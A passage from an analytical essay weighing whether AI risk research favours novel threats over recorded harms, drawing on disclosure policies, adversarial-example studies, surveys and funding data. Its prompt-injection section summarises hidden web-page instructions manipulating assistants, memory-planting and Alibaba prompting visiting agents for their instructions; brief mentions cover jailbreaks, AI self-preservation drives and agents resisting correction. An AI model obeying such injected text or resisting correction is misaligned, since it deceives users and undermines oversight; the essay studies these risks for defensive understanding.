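If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average weights each one in inverse proportion to its error variance. Weights of 75% for the vote and 25% for the data are then correct if the data's error variance is three times the vote's. Lambros and Wilson did not derive their weights this way, and nobody has measured the vote's errors. The rule also fails if the voters share a bias. If most of them overrate new threats, a 75% weight carries most of that error into the combined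 score, and adding more voters like them would not remove it.

### What AI vendors agree to fix

The problems that companies invite outsiders to report are another measure of attention. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these vendors, 36% had no public channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Ten of the 14 policies that addressed prompt injection accepted reports of it, but only 3 of the 11 that addressed jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and 1 of the 7 that addressed hallucinations did the same.

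The researchers compared these policies with 320 cases from the AI Incident Database that involved vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. Vendors such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft paid considerable attention to model theft and to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail, though each accounted for less than 10% of incidents. The 260 research papers in the comparison also concentrated on technical attacks.

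Disclosure programmes exist to find flaws that a company can fix, so this pattern may not reflect a preference for exotic attacks over common harms. OpenAI excludes misleading output from its programme because it is not a standalone flaw with a direct fix, but the company may work on the problem elsewhere. Piao and colleagues also warn that the incident database can miss technical flaws that companies repair quietly.

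Such policies could also affect the OWASP comparison. A vendor that rejects reports of hallucinations is unlikely to publish a security advisory about one, so databases of software flaws may include few hallucinations.

The timing of the policies gives little support to the idea of novelty bias. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copied a model by querying it, but no vendor said it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Some vendors may have accepted them earlier under general rules. Even so, the seven-year delay suggests that companies were slow to respond to a new threat rather than too eager.

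## Academic research on attacks against AI, compared with attacks in the field

The papers that Piao and colleagues examined concentrated on technical attacks that were uncommon among recorded incidents. Researchers in this area have complained about this focus since at least 2018, usually in reference to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known kind, changes too small for a person to notice lead a model to label a photo of a cat as a dog.

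Researchers often find such changes by computing a gradient, which shows how to adjust each pixel to increase the model's error fastest. Doing this directly requires access to the model's internal parameters. An attacker who lacks that access or has an easier way to cheat the system may never try this method.

### The complaint about toy games

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that papers proposing defences had mostly considered "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. The criticism came from inside the field, since Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had also co-written the definition of an adversarial example that the paper adopted.

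In the usual research setup, used in well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image, may change it only by a small, mathematically defined amount, and succeeds if the model mislabels it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. The mathematical limit was also a poor measure of what people notice, since shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel barely alters how it looks but usually counts as a large change.

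The most common justification for this research was the risk that someone could alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a vandal could knock the sign over instead, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows signs down.

Real attackers could do more than make the tiny changes to inputs that newer academic research studied. People who illegally streamed boxing matches cropped the video or refilmed a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers put up with the obvious changes. Spammers made images from scratch. Other researchers had long studied attacks on spam and malware detectors, but the newer research developed largely separately from theirs.

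### What attackers did instead

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports a search of the AI Incident Database that found no attacks using adversarial examples. The team, which included staff from Meta and Norton, also presented three case studies from industry.

The first used data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts then had to check. Most of the pages were hard to classify because they looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found simple tricks that had been known for decades.

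The second case was Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers block attacks at scale, often without machine learning, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning helps most. Spammers don't learn the result immediately and may not know that a model classified them, so they lack the feedback that many academic attacks require.

The third was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries, or attempts, as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries, compared with 608 for the third-placed team, but it was the last of the leading teams to submit, while the third-placed team was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which would miss the extra time the winners took.

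Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. They found 88 on attacking or defending machine learning. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, and three gave a cost in money. None of the cost measurements included human effort.

This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, although they "cannot prove it (yet)". The 9,000 uncertain cases would not have included an attack that made the phishing detector confident that a page was harmless, and victims could not have told journalists about attacks they never noticed. The 88 papers were only about 6% of the total, so the review doesn't show that the topic dominated security research.

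### What practitioners had experienced

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with AI. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said someone had circumvented one of their AI systems, but only five (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning itself. The others mentioned data breaches or stolen computing power, or gave no specifics.

Even among the five, two described self-driving cars that misread images but doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. Another reported that workers labelling training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they felt threatened by automation. This was a real attack on training data, but it required no technical skill.

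Survey respondents who knew more about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them, but having experienced a circumvention made no significant difference. Reading about attacks may make them easier to imagine and therefore more worrying, as the availability heuristic predicts, or informed people may judge the danger better. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and few respondents had any relevant experience.

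Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) later surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and compared their answers about what an outsider could reach with the assumptions in published papers. They found that all six of the most studied types of attack were possible in practice, but that the research was "often too generous with the attacker" about access.

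| What the attacker needs | Usual assumption in the papers | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, to fool a finished model | 100 to 1,000, in 8 of 11 papers | 5% allowed this many, 37% none, 16% fewer than 100 and 16% an unlimited number |
| Control over training data, to corrupt a model | 10–30% of the data, in 13 of 16 papers | Fewer than 11% took this share of their data from public sources |

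Only 4% of respondents gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which an attacker needs to compute gradients directly. But 35% had systems to which attackers could submit inputs without seeing inside the model. The research therefore addressed real weaknesses, but often assumed more access than outsiders usually have.

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) collected 32 AI security incidents and found that many resulted from not following standard security and privacy practices. This supports officials' advice that defenders start with the basics, although 32 cases are too few to show how common each cause is.

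### The case for studying the worst attacker

Researchers who study elaborate attacks reply that a defence must also withstand attacks that nobody has tried yet. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and got around seven. Some of the defences made gradients harder to compute without removing the weakness in the model. Testing them against unskilled attackers would not have revealed this.

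Testing against the strongest attacker can also provide a guarantee, because a defence that works against someone who knows everything about a model should work against someone who has the same options but knows less. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) make this argument about network intrusion detectors in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*. They deliberately assume that the attacker has full access to the detector, though they call this "highly unrealistic" for an outsider.

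A robustness guarantee covers only the kinds of attack it was defined for. For example, a guarantee that a model withstands every tiny change to a stop sign gives no protection when the sign is lying on the ground.

Making a model robust to adversarial examples also usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) estimates when robustness is worth that loss. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. The paper assumes that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model and none succeeds against the robust one, which still makes its usual errors.

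Attacks then raise the ordinary model's error rate by *p* × *A*, since they add errors only where it would otherwise have been right. Making the model robust raises its error rate by *z*. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is better when *z* is less than *p* × *A*. For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, *z* must be less than 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

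Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models, which can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train. They acknowledge that the answer changes if attacks are especially harmful. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the acceptable loss of accuracy in the example rises to 8.7 points. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack and all errors are equally harmful, the acceptable loss falls to about 0.01 points. The decision therefore depends heavily on how often attacks occur, which neither the incident records nor the surveys measure well.

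### How prompt injection moved from papers to the web

Prompt injection, which tops OWASP's list, shows that attackers can adopt a method after researchers demonstrate it. In *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), Greshake and colleagues showed that instructions hidden in a web page could manipulate an AI assistant that read it. Later research mostly tested whether such attacks could succeed under controlled conditions, and did not establish whether anyone was using them.

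Khodayari and colleagues found such instructions in use in web pages collected in October 2025. Site operators had placed 81% of them, and under 2% came from visitors' comments. After adding two more sources, the researchers counted about 1,500 instructions meant to manipulate reputations. 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases, so most of the people responsible probably copied wording instead of inventing attacks.

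Google scanned the web for prompt injections, and most of those it found seemed to be experiments or pranks that did not reproduce the advanced strategies in recent research, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some told an assistant to delete all of the user's files, but Google thought they were unlikely to work. Real attacks were hard to find among what Google's own account describes as an "overwhelming number" of false alarms, many of them from research papers and articles about prompt injection.

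More deliberate uses followed in 2026. The companies that Microsoft caught planting instructions in assistants' memories had a commercial motive. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. In December, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending visiting agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026). The company had used the prompts to counter abuse, so it does not fit the usual picture of an attacker.

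This history is evidence against the view that research on attacks not yet in use is wasted. A defender who relied on incident records in 2023 would have had little reason to prepare for prompt injection, and failing to prepare is the mistake that familiarity bias predicts. But researchers identified the method correctly before there was much evidence of how much harm it would do. Most of the cases in the two web scans were mild or clumsy, so they don't establish that the threat deserved as much attention as it received.

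### Whether publication rewards novelty

One proposed cause of the gap is that scientists need new results to publish. Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that new results are easier to produce by attacking AI systems than by defending them. A researcher can publish an attack by applying a known technique to a new model, while a defence has to withstand many kinds of attack without making the model much less useful.

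Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The ratio of attack to defence papers was 2.1 to 1 at security conferences but only 1.1 to 1 at AI conferences, which suggests that each community's norms affect the balance. The sample may exaggerate the imbalance, because the five most lopsided reviews each concerned one type of attack. Zhang also offers explanations unrelated to novelty. Academics can demonstrate an attack in a laboratory but often can't build and maintain a defence for a commercial product, and companies keep many of their own defences secret.

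Having too many attack papers is also a different problem from having too many papers on unrealistic threats. Gilmer and colleagues criticised "toy games" in papers on defences, and more defence papers would not have helped if they addressed the same improbable attacker.

Studies of science more broadly have found penalties for novelty. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 142 researchers to evaluate 150 medical research proposals. They measured each proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in earlier publications. A little novelty raised scores slightly, but highly novel proposals scored lower.

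*Bias Against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) counted a paper as novel if it cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely to be among the most cited in the long run, but they appeared in less prestigious journals and took longer to gain recognition. A researcher who needed a job or a grant within three years would have reason to choose a safer topic.

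These findings can be reconciled with Zhang's argument. A known attack on a newly released model is a small novelty, because reviewers already understand the method and can see at once that the result is new. A study of an unfamiliar danger with no agreed definition or standard test is a much larger novelty. Neither of the studies behind these findings covered AI security, so this is a guess about how reviewers in that field behave, but it fits the field's history.

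The papers that Gilmer and colleagues criticised offered new methods for the same threat under nearly identical rules. A new method is another way to attack or defend a system, whereas a new threat is a different way for people to be harmed. Rewarding new methods is not necessarily novelty bias, because it can keep a field working on an old threat for years and may even delay work on a new one. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that most research on attacks still concerned fooling finished models, although practitioners were more worried about corrupted training data and stolen models.

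### What has changed since 2025

The gap has narrowed for prompt injection, mainly because attackers have begun to use what researchers described. Researchers have also narrowed it by measuring attacks on the open web and testing products that people use. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days that July, including Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome.

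Adversarial examples show much less sign of change. elShehaby and Matrawy still assume an attacker they consider unrealistic, and no comparable body of incidents has appeared.

Some research on new AI products is also far from real conditions. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews studies of systems that search the web and write reports, and of related search tools. It found that 56% of the studies used simulated or offline data and 32% used the real web. Only five (15%) mainly proposed defences, and none tested a complete attack on a commercial research agent, from planting false information online to corrupting the final report.

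## What AI researchers worry about, compared with recorded harms

Published papers show what researchers can get into print, which may differ from what worries them. In summer 2024, a team at University College London asked people who had recently published on AI, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk, the danger that advanced AI causes human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe, came up in 3.4% of the answers.

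### The UCL survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected author names from 43,325 AI papers posted to an online repository since 2020 and emailed 99,516 of these people, chosen at random. They received 4,260 usable responses, a response rate of about 4%, and 3,718 of these included an answer about the respondent's biggest worry. The team read each answer and assigned it to up to three categories, so the shares in the full list add up to about 137%. The table shows some of these shares.

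| Biggest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Lost jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control (whether AI acts as people intend) | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Fraud | 0.9% |

More of these researchers worried about exaggerated claims about AI than about existential risk. But the figure for existential risk is low partly because the category is narrow. Worries about control, superintelligent systems, human disempowerment and unspecified safety problems are counted separately. If no answer fell into more than one of these five categories, together they would cover 12% of answers, more than malicious use alone. But worries about how people use AI are also split across categories. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical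 use, about twice the combined figure for existential risk and related worries.

In the last two rows of the table, about 126 people named existential risk and about 33 named fraud, although fraud and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the recorded harms that Rao and colleagues examined. A critic could point to this gap, but some of the people who worried about malicious use probably had fraud in mind. Karanam coded most of the answers and, based on that experience, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people who mentioned misuse described a specific example.

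The form of the question also affected the results. When the UCL team offered a list of possible harms, cybercrime was one of the researchers' top three choices, along with disinformation and the use of data without consent. Members of the British public had chosen the same three in an earlier survey. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, and they may leave out harms they consider serious, whether cybercrime or extinction.

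Researchers' answers also varied with their expectations about AI. Just over half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. The team did not define the term, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Of those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed. Their different expectations can explain why one group worried more about superintelligent AI, but its newness can't, because it was equally new to both groups.

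All these figures call for some caution. People who answer a long survey about AI and society may have stronger views on it than the 96% who did not respond, and O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative. The results appeared in March 2026, but respondents answered in June and July 2024, more than a year before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude for much of the work. The sample covered AI researchers in general, including scientists who apply AI in other fields, rather than safety specialists in particular.

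### Why a survey about extinction gives a different picture

In an earlier survey, from 2023, an organisation that focuses on existential risk asked 2,778 AI researchers to estimate the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It recruited them through major conferences and journals, and did not single out safety specialists either.

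O'Donovan and colleagues object that this approach treats researchers as if they could foresee the future, hides how uncertain they are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Those criticisms are fair if the answers are used as forecasts. But asking people for their single biggest worry has limits too, because it shows little about how seriously they take everything else.

The two surveys can therefore give very different impressions without contradicting each other. Take two invented groups of 100 researchers:

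| Invented group | What its members believe | Average probability of extinction | Share naming extinction as their biggest worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 100 give extinction a 5% chance, but worry more about misinformation | 5% | 0% |
| B | Three give extinction a 90% chance and worry about it most, while 97 give it no chance | 2.7% | 3% |

Group A looks more alarmed than group B in a survey like the one from 2023, but less alarmed in a survey like UCL's. Few researchers in the UCL survey named extinction, but this does not show that researchers consider it negligible, because they could still assign it almost any probability on average.

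The UCL survey doesn't show that researchers' priorities are right, either. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so a member of group A who ranked threats by expected loss would probably put extinction first. A researcher might reasonably rank it lower because they have little confidence in the 5% or think that nobody can do much about the danger. But misinformation may also feel more pressing because it is already happening, which would be familiarity bias. Critics who cite the survey as evidence of researchers' good sense have to consider that possibility too.

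### What specialists in AI risk say

Critics mainly aim the charge of novelty bias at professional AI risk researchers, and surveys of this group do find more concern about catastrophe. Members of the panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed in late 2025 needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance. The panel included experts from the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, according to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

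The panel members each picked the three risks that most concerned them for the next five years. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%), and dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5% on average.

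The top five concerns include some of the most dramatic threats on the list, such as weapons and cyberattacks, as well as changes that are usually gradual, such as shifts in power and shared beliefs. AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes was not in the top five, although the answers about dangerous capabilities may reflect some of that fear, since that category includes deception by misaligned systems. Fraud was not in the top five either.

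The panel gave its highest severity ratings to dangerous capabilities, races between AI developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The average ratings for these risks ranged from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means little. False information here means errors that AI spreads unintentionally, which are neither dramatic nor rare.

Even the panel's high probabilities of "catastrophe" may cover gradual harm as well as dramatic events. The researchers first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. This suggests that the scale counts accumulated losses, so years of AI-assisted scams could cross the threshold without any one disaster.

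Individual specialists also disagreed about how much to focus on future risks. One panel member chose fraud, unequal performance across groups and the loss of shared reality because they were "already materialising" and did not depend on speculative breakthroughs.

The panel may still have been more worried than specialists as a whole. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 20% of them completed the survey. Others signed up through a public form. The researchers acknowledge that volunteers may be unusually concerned, and that experts in a subject often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

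*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compares safety researchers with academics and engineers. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers' average | Averages of the other two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 and 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 and 2.93 |
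| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 and 3.36 |

The groups differed much more about how soon AGI might arrive than about whether AI would try to preserve itself. As in the UCL survey, concern about catastrophe was associated with expectations about AGI. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11 divided by 7, for example), which suggests that there may have been only seven of them, and a result from so few people is weak evidence at best.

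Even a larger sample would not explain the gap. People who already fear an AI catastrophe are more likely to become safety researchers, so their concern may predate their exposure to the field and its scenarios. Their concern is therefore weak evidence both of novelty bias and of real danger.

*Expert Survey* (2025) is a different kind of survey and comes closer to measuring marginal value. Researchers from industry, universities and civil society (53 in total, according to the abstract) rated 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security by importance and by how feasible it is to make progress. The areas they considered most promising included tests for dangerous abilities, such as deception and helping with cyberattacks, and better oversight of AI agents.

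Many of these areas concern threats with little or no track record. A specialist could favour them without being drawn to novelty, because early warning takes little effort compared with the harm a catastrophe would do. The respondents compared only technical research areas, so their ratings cannot show whether a test for deception would prevent more harm than better fraud checks at a bank. *Expert Survey* also warns that without such rankings, money may go to "the most visible labs or currently prevailing research paradigms". That would be a bias towards what is already fashionable rather than what is new.

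### Comparing lists of risks with recorded incidents

Surveys record worries but don't compare them with what has happened. Rao and colleagues attempted this comparison with three sources. They drew researchers' views from 967 risks taken from 43 published frameworks, which are lists that sort AI risks into categories. They drew developers' views from 37,401 mentions of risk in model cards on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Model cards describe an AI model's uses and limits. For harms, they used 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

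| Category | Researchers' risks | Developers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 17% | 4% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 6% | 10% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 18% | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 7% | Under 1% | 2% |
| Discrimination, toxic content and system failures | About 40% | 81% | 51% |

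The gap between the risks people describe and the recorded harms from malicious use is widest among developers. Most of the risks they described were bias or technical failures, such as a model being unable to handle texts longer than 128 tokens (the short chunks into which models divide text). This is to be expected in documents about how a model performs.

Researchers also gave malicious use and misinformation less space than their share of incidents. The space they gave to socioeconomic and environmental harm exceeded its share of incidents by the widest margin. About two thirds of the entries on that topic concern the concentration of power, inequality and worse jobs, damage to the environment, and the declining value of human work. The rest concern weak regulation and races between AI developers, which are mainly causes of harm and so would rarely appear as incidents even if they were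 important. A car crash reported in the news might get an entry in the incident database, but the lack of a law that could have prevented the crash would not.

Compared with the recorded incidents, researchers most overrepresent undramatic topics, which does not suggest that drama distracted them from fraud. But the broad categories could still hide a smaller excess of attention to dramatic threats, because rogue AI is grouped with ordinary malfunctions, and AI-assisted weapons with scams. Fraud and manipulation (15% of recorded incidents) and disinformation and surveillance (7%) account for nearly all the recorded malicious use, so almost none of it involves weapons and cyberattacks. If a substantial part of the researchers' 17% for malicious use concerns weapons and cyberattacks, they gave those threats more space than their share of incidents, and the shortfall on fraud is larger than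 the table shows.

### How much the gaps mean

Part of the gap for malicious use may come from how Rao and colleagues classified the data. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to classify the incidents, while people had classified the researchers' risks. When they tested GPT-4o on the researchers' list, its labels matched the human ones 83% of the time. In 32 cases, about 3% of the list, it labelled a risk as malicious use where people had used another category. Rao and colleagues point out that some of these labels were defensible, because the categories overlap. But if GPT-4o labelled incidents the same way, the extra malicious-use labels could explain more than half of the five-point gap between 22% and 17%, unless it also missed a similar number of genuine cases. The 14-point gap for socioeconomic and environmental harm is too large to explain this way.

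A more basic problem is that the number of entries a framework gives a risk does not measure how much effort researchers put into it. A framework is meant to cover every kind of risk, so fraud may get one entry out of 20 whether it causes 1% of all harm or half of it. A risk that is hard to define may also need several entries, while a familiar one such as scams may need only one. Counts of safety papers and grants come closer to measuring effort.

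The developers' figures have a different weakness, which is that they include copied text. Of the 64,116 model cards with a section on risks, 52,983 had kept the default template. Many of the others copied their text from another card, and Rao and colleagues deliberately counted the copies, because the same risk can also appear in several research papers or news reports. A company's paragraph about bias would therefore count a thousand times if a thousand developers copied it. The low figure for malicious use partly reflects what a few developers happened to write in cards that many others copied.

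Rao and colleagues defend the researchers' emphasis on social harms as "forward-looking", since such harms take longer to develop. They may be right, but the incidents can't confirm it, and people who study rogue AI can make the same defence. A critic who accepts that inequality deserves more attention than its share of incidents would suggest can't dismiss rogue AI merely because its share is under 1%. They would need another reason, such as evidence that rogue AI is unlikely or that present research on it achieves little.

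### Where the charge still has force

The charge of novelty bias looks wrong for AI researchers in general. Few of them name extinction as their biggest worry, and the published frameworks differ most from the incident record in giving more emphasis to slow social harm. There is more support for the complaint that fraud gets too little attention, since few researchers mentioned it by name and the risk specialists left it out of their top five. But neglecting fraud doesn't necessarily mean they were distracted by something new.

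A critic could limit the charge of novelty bias to the specialists, who rank weapons and cyberattacks first. Incident counts alone would not prove it, because they don't measure how much worse one such attack could be than a scam. The specialists' severity ratings do support their ranking of weapons, but the same people produced both, so the ratings aren't an independent check.

O'Donovan and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their survey, recommending that policymakers and researchers work on risks "already of clear public concern" instead of speculating about future ones. They found that researchers and the public share many worries, but this agreement does not establish how much harm a threat will do. Both groups may worry about disinformation because they have seen it. Neither has seen an AI catastrophe, so a government that waited for public concern might prepare for one too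 late.

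## Where the money goes, and whether catastrophe crowds out present harm

Funding is a stricter measure of attention than survey answers, because money spent on one problem cannot be spent on another. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 philanthropic funders of AI safety. By its estimates, they gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Most aim to prevent catastrophes, and few pay for work on fraud, discrimination or other harms that AI already causes.

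### Who pays for AI safety

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250m | Biological and cyber defence, model safety, AI's effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Advice to large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
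| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | Safety work and cooperation in Europe and Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly existential risk from AI |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Academic research |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1.2m | $4m | Individuals and new projects |
| Four others | $6m | $74m | Various |

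Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It supplied almost three quarters of the 2025 total. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its commitments to technical AI safety, security and training rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, about as much as in all of 2025.

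By contrast, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026.

These totals are rough. Some money appears twice because one funder gives to another, and the 2026 column includes plans and guesses. Manifund also counts everything the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025, although *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share at 86%.

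Government and company spending is harder to add up. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, with money from Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Two American government research agencies run a programme that offers universities about $1.5 million per award. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

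None of these figures covers the full budget of a government institute or a company's own safety team. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* calls its estimates probably conservative and leaves out spending by AI companies. That spending could be large, since the companies employ many safety researchers.

Sorting the money by problem is even harder. Trace, a database that Manifund launched in August 2026, covers $3.5 billion in grants and labels them by cause. But Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the labels, that the labels may be inaccurate, and that some totals are guesses.

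Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep safety measures working even if a model tries to subvert them, received more than $70 million over two years. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving invited people to found new safety organisations. It automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, which would probably exclude a plan to help banks detect cloned voices.

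Some of this money could still help defenders deal with ordinary threats. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists grants for Cybench, which tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and for tools that prove AI-written code correct.

### Comparing AI safety with other protection

Organisations spend far more on ordinary security. The research firm Gartner forecast in July 2025 that they would spend $213 billion on information security that year, more than 350 times what the funders on Manifund's list gave. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in January 2024 that Meta alone had spent about $5 billion on safety and security the previous year, a category that includes content moderation.

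These figures show that society as a whole does not spend more on rogue AI than on stolen passwords. They do not show whether either gets too much, because they measure different things. The security figures count what companies spend on products and analysts to avoid losses of their own, while the AI safety figures count donations, mostly for research, policy work and training.

It would be fairer to compare donations for AI safety with donations for work on fraud or discrimination. But those donations are hard to separate from ordinary budgets, because banks, phone companies, police forces and online platforms all spend money on fraud prevention, and fairness research is done in many university departments and company teams.

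Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists gave $9–15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That would put AI safety giving at $450–750 million in 2024. Manifund's list adds up to about the same for 2025, even though the largest funder more than doubled its giving between those years, so the two estimates must differ in what they cover. If climate giving has not changed since 2023, it would be five to eight times the total expected for AI safety in 2026.

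### What researchers publish

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or corrupted images. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained the papers on extinction, along with mathematical work on agents that modify themselves or resist correction.

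The review concludes that the field is much broader than its public association with existential risk suggests. This is good but limited evidence against the claim that AI safety research consists mainly of speculation about superintelligence. Some work on rogue AI falls outside the smallest group because the review classifies conflicts between an agent's goals and human preferences as "lack of control enforcement". The search also ended in November 2023 and did not cover the online forums where much discussion of catastrophe takes place.

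The search terms matter even more. The review included only papers that mentioned AI or machine learning together with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" is a standard statistical term, so the search brought in many papers on making classifiers accurate with messy data, work that does little for victims of scams. The terms did not include "fair", "bias" or "fraud". The review can therefore show that catastrophe did not dominate the published field, but not that present social harms received enough attention.

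*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) examined 1,178 papers from leading companies and universities on the safety and reliability of generative AI. It found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to problems that appear once models are in use, such as bias, had declined. It also found gaps in research on misinformation, finance, healthcare and addictive features.

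This comes closer to the pattern critics describe, since one kind of work grew as another declined. But fear of catastrophe is only one possible cause. Alignment research includes teaching a chatbot to follow instructions, which makes the chatbot easier to sell. A company may also avoid publishing evidence of bias in a product people already use.

### The case for funding what others neglect

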